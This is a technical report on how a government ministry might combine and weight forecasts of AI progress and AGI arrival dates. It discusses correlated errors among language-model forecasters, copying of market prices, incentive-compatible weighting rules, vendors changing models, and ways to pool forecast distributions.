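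If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the forecasters are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. This is the formula used earlier for correlated benchmarks, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. The result stays below 1/ρ however many forecasters the ministry adds.

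| Correlation of errors | Three forecasters are worth | Ten are worth | Any number is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row is the average correlation that Spiro (2026) measured in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. On average, the models also put the chance of "yes" 7 to 14 percentage points too high, a shared bias that the formula leaves out.

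A high correlation between forecasters' errors doesn't prove that they share a source. If two people independently guess 40 or 60 percent for each of many coin tosses, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both errors depend on the same unpredictable outcome. Spiro's questions were more predictable than coin tosses, since the Metaculus crowd's average squared error was about half the models'. But the models saw only each question's title and background, so some of their common error may come from lacking the same news. Some models had probably also seen answers in their training data, though the correlation was just as high after Spiro removed the suspicious questions.

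These models are old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, cites a comparison of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of averaging many models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), an average of 28 COVID-19 models had an error of 0.66 relative to a simple baseline, compared with 0.67 for the best single model. If the models had been unbiased and equally accurate, with independent errors, averaging would have cut the typical error by a factor of about five.

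### What a different forecaster adds

The squared error of an equal-weight average equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean. In the ministry's first example, the four forecasts of 82, 78, 64 and 72 had an average squared error of 62. Their average squared distance from the mean of 74 was 46, so the squared error of the average was 16. The ministry can calculate the distance before the outcome is known, and so can check how much a new source would add to the disagreement in the pool.

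Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Mantic, one of the forecasting startups, in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions and tried every way of dividing five forecasts among them, with at most three from one model. The best combination used four models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered its score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the size of Grok 4's advantage is uncertain.

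Expert panels could lose their independence if the members consult the same models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than their movement toward the truth would explain. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out that the models had some influence.

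### Copying the market price

An automated forecaster can build a good record by repeating a prediction market's price. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for automated forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and supplies the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the results up to August 11, 2026, and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none demonstrably did better.

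That comparison is slightly harsh, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompts. But copying the older price would have scored at least as well as 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard.

The institute ran its own baseline models with and without the market price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, compared with 50 for a system that always said 50 percent. With it, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have got by copying the price. Nearly all of their apparent skill therefore came from the market. The ministry couldn't expect such a system to do well on a question about next year's exam scores if no market covered it.

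Nine of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation with the market price above 0.99. One leading anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price 67 percent of the time. Dominus cautions that resemblance doesn't prove copying. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, and two competent forecasters would often agree closely on such questions. The human superforecasters had also seen the price.

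Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes two of the leading systems. Cassi combines several models, and Torchcast uses both its own models and commercial ones. If the ministry subscribed to both systems, it couldn't tell from their forecasts alone whether it was paying for the same underlying model twice.

The ministry should suspect a common source when forecasts are much closer to one another than to the outcomes, or when they all move within days of a METR release. It can ask a vendor which outside models and data its system relies on, and whether the system has access to market prices or other people's forecasts. A vendor can answer these questions without revealing how its system works. If the vendor refuses, the ministry can send it unpublished questions that no market covers and score the answers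 separately. Forecasters found to share a source should split one starting weight.

### Why a forecaster might not report its belief

An AI company might attract investors with a high forecast or discourage regulation with a low one. Su's decision maker ignores such motives. Self-interest also affects forecasts outside AI. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) mention weather forecasters who report a 5 percent chance of rain as 25 percent because people dislike unexpected rain.

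Roughgarden and Schrijvers study a narrower motive, the desire for as much weight as possible in the combined forecast. Experts gain weight by keeping their losses low, so they may report something other than what they believe. Whether an honest report minimizes their expected loss depends on the loss function. Suppose a company believes an event has a 60 percent chance. If the loss is the absolute error, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a report of 100 percent has an expected loss of 0.4. With squared error, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.24 and the report of 100 percent still has 0.4, so the company does best by reporting what it believes.

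For that reason, an expert who wants the highest expected weight will report honestly if the ministry multiplies the expert's weight by one minus a multiple of the expert's squared error. The same holds for a group of experts who collude to raise their total weight. But these results apply to the weights before the ministry rescales them to sum to one. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that forecasters care about their share after rescaling, since doubling everyone's weight would give nobody more influence. They show that rescaling can reward a false report even when the ministry uses squared error.

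For example, suppose three forecasters have equal weights. The first believes an event has a 50 percent chance, and the other two report zero. The ministry uses hedge with a learning rate of 0.5, which is 1/(2B) when B, the largest possible loss, is 1.

| First forecaster's report | Its weight if the event happens | Its weight if it doesn't | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.11% | 30.62% | 36.36% |
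| 54% | 42.58% | 30.18% | 36.38% |
| 60% | 43.21% | 29.46% | 36.34% |

The first forecaster does best by reporting about 54 percent. The other two have large losses if the event happens, so a small improvement in the first forecaster's loss gains it more weight in that case than if the event doesn't happen. The distortion gains it very little, between 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points of weight.

### Updates that reward honest reports

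Freeman and colleagues remove the distortion with an update that never needs rescaling:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)).

A forecaster gains weight if its loss is below the average and loses weight if its loss is above it. The gains and losses cancel, so the weights still sum to one. Each forecaster's new weight falls linearly as its own loss rises, so a forecaster maximizes its expected weight by minimizing its expected loss. In the example, the expected weight is 36.11 percent for an honest report of 50 percent, 36.09 percent for a report of 54 percent and 36.00 percent for a report of 60 percent. The proof is for yes-or-no events, but the same reasoning works for a benchmark score if the loss is squared error, because a forecaster minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the average score it expects.

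This honesty requires accepting a weaker guarantee. The average regret is at most 2B√(ln M / T), so with five committees the bound takes 644 rounds to fall below 0.1B, compared with 33 for hedge with squared error. Freeman and colleagues also tested their update on people's forecasts of 267 American football games in a season. It did about as well as a standard update of the same form, but worse than hedge. The forecasters had been competing on a public leaderboard rather than for weight in these algorithms, so the test couldn't show whether honest incentives improve forecasts.

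This update encourages honest reports only from forecasters who care only about their weight in the next round. A forecaster that plans further ahead might accept a worse result now for more weight later, though the gains were very small in the examples Freeman and colleagues found. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary hedge keeps these forecasters almost honest if the learning rate is low. With a rate η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is a worse choice than some other report, whatever its rivals do. At a rate of 0.01, reports would stay within 4 percentage points of the forecaster's belief. The result doesn't apply at the rate of 0.5 used above. A low rate also makes learning slow. With five forecasters, the paper's bound on average regret falls below 0.1B only after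 6,438 rounds.

Forecasters are much more tempted to misreport their beliefs when the winner takes everything. Frongillo and colleagues give an example with three forecasters and an event whose true probability is 50 percent. One forecasts 50 percent, another 90 and the third 10. The first is the best forecaster but can't win, because one of the others will be closer whatever happens. If it forecast 0 or 100 percent, it would have an even chance of winning. In 2017 the winner of a forecasting contest on the data science site Kaggle admitted to skewing his predictions. The ministry should therefore avoid giving all the weight to the forecaster with the best record and be wary of publishing a ranking.

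*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method that makes complete honesty the best policy for forecasters who plan ahead while achieving vanishing average regret. For every past round, the method picks one forecaster at random and gives that forecaster a penalty point with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on the forecaster's loss. It then follows the forecaster with the fewest points. The ministry would therefore follow one forecaster at a time and lose the benefit of averaging.

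### Companies that want something other than weight

All these results assume that forecasters want weight. A company may care much more about the headlines its forecast gets. Suppose its honest forecast of the exam score is right on average, and it adds 10 points for publicity. Its expected squared error rises by 100. With four equally weighted forecasters and a learning rate of 1/800, the extra loss would reduce its weight from 25 to about 23 percent. Before that reduction, the exaggeration would have raised the ministry's forecast by 2.5 points. No update slow enough to suit a short record can reduce the company's weight enough to deter it.

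The models also assume that forecasters can't influence the outcome. But a company can train a model specifically for the exam, or hold back a better one until January, so that the year-end score matches its forecast. The company would then seem better at forecasting than it is. Its forecast could still be useful, because a company's plans are evidence of what will happen, but the company might behave differently once the ministry's decisions depend on the score.

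Two other assumptions fit AI poorly. Frongillo and colleagues, like Komiyama and colleagues, assume that forecasters regard the outcomes of different rounds as independent, but one year's AI progress clearly affects expectations for the next. The proofs also assume that an algorithm gives weights directly to forecasters, so they don't cover HECA's first stage, which chooses committee members by regression.

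A company whose errors nearly always favor its own interests may be deliberately biasing its forecasts, though ordinary optimism would produce the same pattern. Comparing public and private statements can help distinguish the two. The AI Futures Project reports that some company researchers repeat their predictions of rapid progress in private, which makes it less likely that they make them for publicity. The ministry could ask companies for sealed forecasts that it will publish only after the outcome is known. It should ask for the score they expect on average rather than their target, and have them declare any planned releases or financial interests tied to the outcome. An independent tester should measure the outcome.

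### A new model under an old name

A vendor can replace its system overnight without changing the product's name, and the ministry would then judge the new system by the old one's record. Sometimes the change is gradual. Between January and July 2026, for example, Cassi improved how its system gathers and organizes information, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Hedge responds slowly to such changes because it has to undo the whole record. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed *fixed share* for cases where the best forecaster changes over time. After each hedge update, the ministry takes a fraction α of every forecaster's weight and divides the total equally among all *d* forecasters. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) writes the rule as

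new weight = (1 − α) × hedge weight + α/*d*.

When α is zero, this is ordinary hedge, and when α is one, the weights are always equal. For any α above zero, no forecaster's weight can fall below α/*d*, so a forecaster that improves can regain weight quickly.

Suppose the ministry combines a vendor's system with an expert panel, starting from equal weights and using a learning rate of 1/800. The panel's squared error is 200 in every round. The vendor's is 360 at first, then drops to 40 when the vendor secretly installs a better model.

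| | Hedge | Fixed share, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's weight after 20 poor rounds | 1.8% | 13.2% |
| Good rounds needed to regain half the weight | 20 | 8 |
| Vendor's weight after 8 poor rounds | 16.8% | 22.6% |
| Good rounds needed to regain half the weight | 8 | 6 |

By symmetry, fixed share also speeds up the response when a bad model replaces a good one, which is the more dangerous change for the ministry. But it also leaves more weight on a persistently poor forecaster. The speedup is much smaller after 8 rounds than after 20, because hedge has shifted less weight that must be reversed. At one round a year, fixed share would make little difference for the first several years.

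The earlier proof for squared error extends to fixed share, which lets us compare the combination with a sequence of forecasters, such as one for the first ten rounds and another for the next ten. With five committees, one switch in 20 rounds and α at 0.05, the combination's average loss exceeds that of the best such sequence by at most 0.71B. Herbster and Warmuth show that this extra loss grows with the number of switches. A vendor that changes its model every few months could therefore make its record almost useless.

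If the vendor announces a major change, the ministry can do better by treating the new version as a new forecaster. It could give the new version part of the old one's weight, since the two probably share some methods, and collect forecasts from both on the same questions for a few rounds.

### Forecasters who answer only some questions

A new version has no forecasts for earlier rounds, and established forecasters sometimes skip a question. A *specialist* rule handles both cases by treating absent forecasters as asleep. The ministry combines the forecasts it has, using rescaled weights as suggested earlier. After the outcome arrives, it updates only the weights of the forecasters who answered, then rescales those weights to their original total.

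In the ministry's first example, suppose the first company skips the question and all four forecasters start with a weight of 0.25. The other three forecast 78, 64 and 72, so the combined forecast is 71.3. Their squared errors are 64, 36 and 4. With a learning rate of 1/800, their weights become 0.241, 0.249 and 0.260, which still add up to 0.75, and the first company keeps its 0.25.

Under this rule, forecasters can still gain by choosing which questions to answer. If the company had submitted its forecast of 82, its weight would have dropped to 0.225. ForecastBench requires entries to answer at least 95 percent of the questions and fills in 50 percent for any missing forecast. The ministry could likewise require an answer to every question, except on subjects a forecaster has declared in advance that it won't cover.

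A sudden change in the size or direction of a vendor's errors may mean that the vendor has changed its model, but the ministry would notice too late because outcomes arrive only once a year. It could instead send the vendor the same questions several times and look for unusual jumps in the answers when there has been no news. It would first need to know how much the answers normally vary, because, as Aitchison and colleagues point out, even an unchanged system can answer the same question differently.

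A simpler approach is to require disclosure in the contract. Every forecast should carry a date and a version label, like ForecastBench's entry "Cassi-2026-05-10". The vendor should also give notice before replacing a model, including any commercial model its system depends on, and keep the old version running long enough for both versions to answer one full set of questions.

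## Pooling forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

The hedge algorithm needs a loss after every round, but a forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2031 produces no loss until the milestone is reached. Suppose three forecasters name 2028, 2031 and 2050. If nothing has happened by the end of 2031, the ministry knows that the first two were too early, but not by how much, or whether the third is any better. It can measure all three errors only when the event happens, and by then it has just one outcome and no longer needs forecasts of that event.

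### What a year without the event reveals

The ministry can calculate a loss every year by asking for probabilities instead of dates. Each January it asks forecasters how likely the event is to happen by the end of December, and it scores their answers as it would for any other yes-or-no question. If the year passes without the event, the forecasters who thought it likely get a larger loss.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published forecasts that allow such a calculation. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers. The last column below is approximate because it comes from linear interpolation between their published percentiles.

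| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 50% |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 30% |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% |

If 2027 ends without an automated coder, the squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. The largest possible loss is 1, so hedge would use a learning rate of 1/2. The ministry could also use Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With equal starting weights, the two methods give these results.

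| Forecaster | Hedge, no arrival | Bayes, no arrival | Hedge, arrival | Bayes, arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 31% | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| Halstead | 34% | 35% | 33% | 30% |
| Lifland | 35% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

Bayes' rule is a version of hedge with a learning rate of 1 and a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. It moves the weights faster, but with three forecasters, the combination's total loss still never exceeds the best forecaster's by more than ln 3, or about 1.1. However, a forecaster that gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

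Until the event happens, both methods shift weight toward whoever expects it latest, because a forecaster who says "never" has a perfect record up to that point. Suppose a rival gives the event a 10 percent chance every year, and it happens in the eleventh year. Under Bayes' rule, the rival's weight falls from 50 to 26 percent over the first ten years, then jumps to 100 percent. With squared error, the rival's total loss over the eleven years is 0.91, compared with 1 for the "never" forecaster, so hedge would give them nearly equal weights even afterward. The ministry shouldn't read a few years of rising weight on the late forecasters as evidence that the event is far off.

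Lifland and colleagues assumed in their August forecasts that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a year without an automated coder can't count as evidence against the forecasts. The ministry would also need somebody to judge whether the event had happened, since the definition depends on what a company would rather do.

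Another approach is to compare actual progress with the pace a forecast predicted. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months later. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that actual progress was at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Dividing by 0.65 gives a wait of 32 to 51 months, which puts the leap between late 2027 and mid-2029, the range they report. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent. At 90 percent, the leap would fall between about spring 2027 and spring 2028.

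This gives the ministry something to measure years before the event, but it assumes that the pace stays constant and that the scenario has the right steps in the right order. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, not counting any speedup from AI doing the research. If the steps are wrong, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about what follows.

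### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters who discuss AI "timelines" often mean different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible meanings, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. The best-known forecasts also differ in their conditions.

| Source | Event | Forecast | Condition |
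|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI by a four-part definition that includes robotics | Median 2033 | None stated |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Development as fast as feasible |
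| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI company leaders, early 2025 | AGI, without a clear definition | Within 2 to 5 years | None stated |

The figures for Metaculus, the researchers and the company leaders come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. When the same survey asked researchers about automating all occupations, they gave only a 20 percent chance of it happening by 2079. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two forecasts should be close, but the change of wording made the forecast decades later.

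LEAP has the most detailed definition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system counts as AGI if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much to run as human labor, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same results describes a higher standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks.

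LEAP's median year of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100, and the experts' median answer gave that an 80 percent chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or about 40 percent, rather than 50 percent. The same conversion applied to the experts' quartiles gives a chance of about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. The conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

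The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues cover two milestones that come after the automated coder. One is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work and which the forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

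If the ministry averaged 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher with LEAP's 2050, it would get a date around 2038, which is not a forecast of either event. Both forecasts could be right if a company built the AI researcher in 2027 and kept it for internal use, and a commercial system that satisfied most LEAP panelists arrived much later.

Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, though. AI that automates all white-collar work is close to what LEAP calls AGI, yet LEAP's median expert gave it only about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039. The LEAP experts answered in April and May, months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That estimate surprised even the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup from AI by November.

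The forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 at the start of the year. It was mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project, and November 2027 by August. The ministry should therefore compare only forecasts made at about the same time.

To convert one forecast into another, the ministry would need the forecaster's whole probability distributions for the wait until the first event and the wait between the two events, because it can't simply add the medians. Suppose the first event is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, and the second is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 9 years later, independently of the first wait. Each wait has a median of 2 years, but the median of the total is 10 years, not 4.

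A forecast of what a panel will say also has to be converted into a forecast of the event itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, gives an example in which a forecaster thinks there is a 23 percent chance that AI progress will be "rapid" by 2030. The forecaster expects the panel to say "rapid" with 90 percent probability if progress is rapid and 20 percent probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36 percent. To get back from 36 to 23 percent, the ministry would need to know how reliable the forecaster thinks the panel is.

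LEAP instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid". The institute first reported the answer as experts' probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after titotal and another critic objected. It asked about the panel because researchers can score such a forecast even if people never agree on whether progress was rapid.

Avoiding conversion would be much simpler. The ministry could write one definition and ask every forecaster for the chance that it will be met by each of several fixed dates, and the chance that it will never be met.

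### Three ways to pool distributions

Even when the forecasts concern the same event, the ministry has to choose how to combine them. Suppose that at the start of 2027 it has three forecasts, with medians at the end of 2028, 2031 and 2050, which are 2, 5 and 24 years away. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each forecaster's uncertainty about the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster then gives an 80 percent chance that the wait will be between 0.28 and 3.6 times their median.

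*Averaging probabilities* means choosing a date and averaging the forecasts' chances that the event will have happened by then. For the end of 2030, the three chances are 76, 41 and 4 percent, so the average is 40 percent.

*Averaging quantiles* means averaging the dates at which the forecasters reach a given probability. The three forecasters reach 50 percent after 2, 5 and 24 years, which average 10.3 years, so the combined median is in 2037.

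To compute the *logarithmic pool*, the ministry multiplies the three forecasters' probabilities for each possible year, takes the cube root, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For 2028, the probabilities are 26, 13 and 0.6 percent. The cube root of their product is 5.7 percent, and rescaling raises it to about 9.5 percent. The plain average would be 13 percent.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance by the end of 2030 |
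|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | 2034 | 76% |
| Middle forecaster | 2028 | 2031 | 2045 | 41% |
| Late forecaster | 2033 | 2050 | 2113 | 4% |
| Average of probabilities | 2028 | 2032 | 2069 | 40% |
| Average of quantiles | 2029 | 2037 | 2064 | 17% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2028 | 2033 | 2049 | 33% |

The combined medians differ by five years, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 ranges from 17 to 40 percent. A ministry using the same three forecasts could therefore decide for or against preparing for an early arrival, depending on how it combined them.

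Averaging quantiles gives the late forecaster the most influence, because 24 years adds far more to an average than 2 or 5. The result also depends on the scale. If the ministry averaged the logarithms of the waits instead, the median would be in 2033, and the whole distribution would match the logarithmic pool, since these three curves have the same shape. The method can't handle a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen, because some of that forecaster's quantiles don't exist. LEAP's experts pose a similar problem, because they didn't say how the last 20 percent is spread after 2100.

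The logarithmic pool gives every forecaster something close to a veto. If the late forecaster had given zero probability to every year before 2040, the pooled probability for those years would also have been zero, whatever the other two thought. The pool also hides disagreement, because with these curves the pooled forecast has the same relative width as each individual forecast, however far apart their medians are. The exponents of 1/3 have to sum to one for the same reason that ordinary combination weights do.

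Averaging probabilities looks best for the ministry's purpose. It keeps the disagreement visible, with an 80 percent range from 2028 to 2069, and allows a chance of "never". It also suits the yearly update. If 2027 passes without the event, removing that year from the pooled forecast and rescaling the rest is the same as updating the weights by Bayes' rule, from a third each to 28, 35 and 37 percent. With the logarithmic pool, the same calculation leaves the weights equal.

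The choice between averaging the medians and averaging the probabilities matters less when forecasters roughly agree. For the three August forecasts of the automated coder, both methods give a combined median around the end of 2028.

Each of these methods requires knowing what a forecaster's single year represents. The middle forecaster above has a median of 2031, but their most likely year is 2028, because arrival could be delayed by much more than it could come early. *AI 2027* has a similar gap. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A ministry that entered 2027 as a median would have made their forecast look earlier than it was.

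### Borrowing weights from short-run questions

Since arrival dates produce so few losses, the ministry might use weights that forecasters earned on questions about benchmarks and revenue. Suppose these short-run questions gave the early, middle and late forecasters weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The average of their probabilities for arrival by the end of 2030 would rise from 40 to 58 percent. Reversing the weights would lower it to 22 percent.

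AI Digest's survey for 2025 offers little support for such weights. Epoch AI grouped the respondents by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later had a mean of 0.059 (higher is better). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If the ministry gave the two groups equal weights and updated them on these scores using hedge with a learning rate of 1, the earlier group would end up with 48 percent and the later group with 52 percent.

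Epoch AI suggests why benchmark scores may not separate the two groups. People with later dates may expect equally fast progress on benchmarks but think that the scores are weaker evidence of whether AI can do real work. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades, and how he interprets benchmarks is a central difference between his view and Lifland's. Two such forecasters could agree on every benchmark score and still have forecasts 20 years apart, in which case no number of benchmark rounds would show the ministry whom to trust.

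A good general forecasting record may not carry over to AI timelines either. 80,000 Hours notes that forecasters who do well on near-term political and economic events may do badly on distant, radically new ones. They may find AI hard to forecast even in the short run. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it did.

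The best case for borrowing is that short-run and long-run forecasts often rest on the same assumption about the speed of progress. A forecaster who assumes too slow a trend for next year's scores, as Todd did in early 2025, will probably also forecast AGI too late. In Todd's comparison of groups, superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts somewhat faster progress, and company leaders the fastest. Their forecasts of when AGI will arrive follow roughly the same order, from latest to earliest, although the median for LEAP's superforecasters (2047) is now slightly earlier than the median for its experts (2050).

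In a 2022 survey, AI researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. In the 2023 survey, their median date for AI that can do every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The researchers evidently treated short-run surprises as evidence about the distant future, and a ministry could do the same.

But forecasters who have learned from a mistake no longer deserve the same penalty for it. Todd says he had corrected his assumptions by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately after that. If the ministry lowered the weight of everyone whose forecasts were too slow in early 2025, it might penalize them for views they no longer hold. It would do better to show forecasters their errors and ask for new dates before it changes any weights.

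If the ministry borrows weights anyway, it should learn them from questions on which early and late forecasters actually disagree, such as how much work companies hand over to AI. It should also move only part of the way from equal weights to the borrowed ones. Using weights halfway between equal and the 60, 30 and 10 percent above, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would be 49 percent. No evidence shows that halfway is right, so the ministry should also report the equal-weight figure of 40 percent.

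### Weighting without outcomes

The AI Futures Project sets some of its weights by judgment. In August, each of the three authors chose weights for three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. The methods gave similar dates, so the weights mattered little.

*Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) calculates weights from the forecasts themselves. The method looks for moments when the forecasts for a question suddenly change, presumably because of news, and gives less weight to forecasts made before them. It sorts the forecasts into five equal ranges between 0 and 100 percent. For every point in the sequence, it calculates the probability that the latest real change happened there. A forecast's weight is the probability that the latest change came before it.

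For example, suppose the method estimated a 70 percent chance that the latest change followed METR's report in autumn 2026, a 20 percent chance that it came in April, and a 10 percent chance that nothing had changed since the first forecast. Forecasts made after the report would get a weight of 1, those made between April and the report 0.3, and earlier ones 0.1. The combined forecast is the weighted median.

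Hassoun and colleagues tested this on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, combining the forecasts available at three points in each question's life.

| Method, using the median | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Weights from change points | 0.137 |
| Equal weights | 0.143 |
| Most recent 20 percent of forecasts only | 0.143 |
| Weights that decay steadily with age | 0.151 |

The method improved on equal weights by about 4 percent. The questions averaged 893 forecasts each and stayed open for an average of 145 days, so the method had plenty of data for finding changes. Three forecasters who revise their dates every quarter would give it almost no data. The advantage was also smaller when the researchers tried the method on forecasts of quantities instead of probabilities.

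The method also gives more weight to recent forecasts, whether or not they are accurate. On some questions, the crowd moved toward the wrong answer, perhaps because it overreacted to news, and the weighted median followed. Hassoun and colleagues acknowledge that no such method can remove a bias that the whole crowd shares. For arrival dates, the ministry could get much of the method's benefit by discarding forecasts that predate major news and that forecasters haven't confirmed since.

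*Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Each forecaster predicts what the others will say and earns a better score for coming closer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions that did have outcomes, randomly assigning some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

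That result shows that the method can motivate people to forecast carefully, which is useful when nobody will know the outcome for decades, but it doesn't show that the scores identify the best forecaster. In LEAP's eighth wave, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3, both close to the experts' 3.4. Under reciprocal scoring, each group would have scored very well against the other two. Todd had forecast 6 hours, so he would have scored badly, although by October his forecast seemed to be on track.

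If the ministry turned such scores into weights, it would shift weight toward the middle of the pool and away from anyone with unusual information. That would make the combined forecast worse when the whole pool is too slow. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scoring against outcomes. The ministry could likewise use it to reward careful answers about distant dates, while keeping the weights equal until real outcomes justify changing them.
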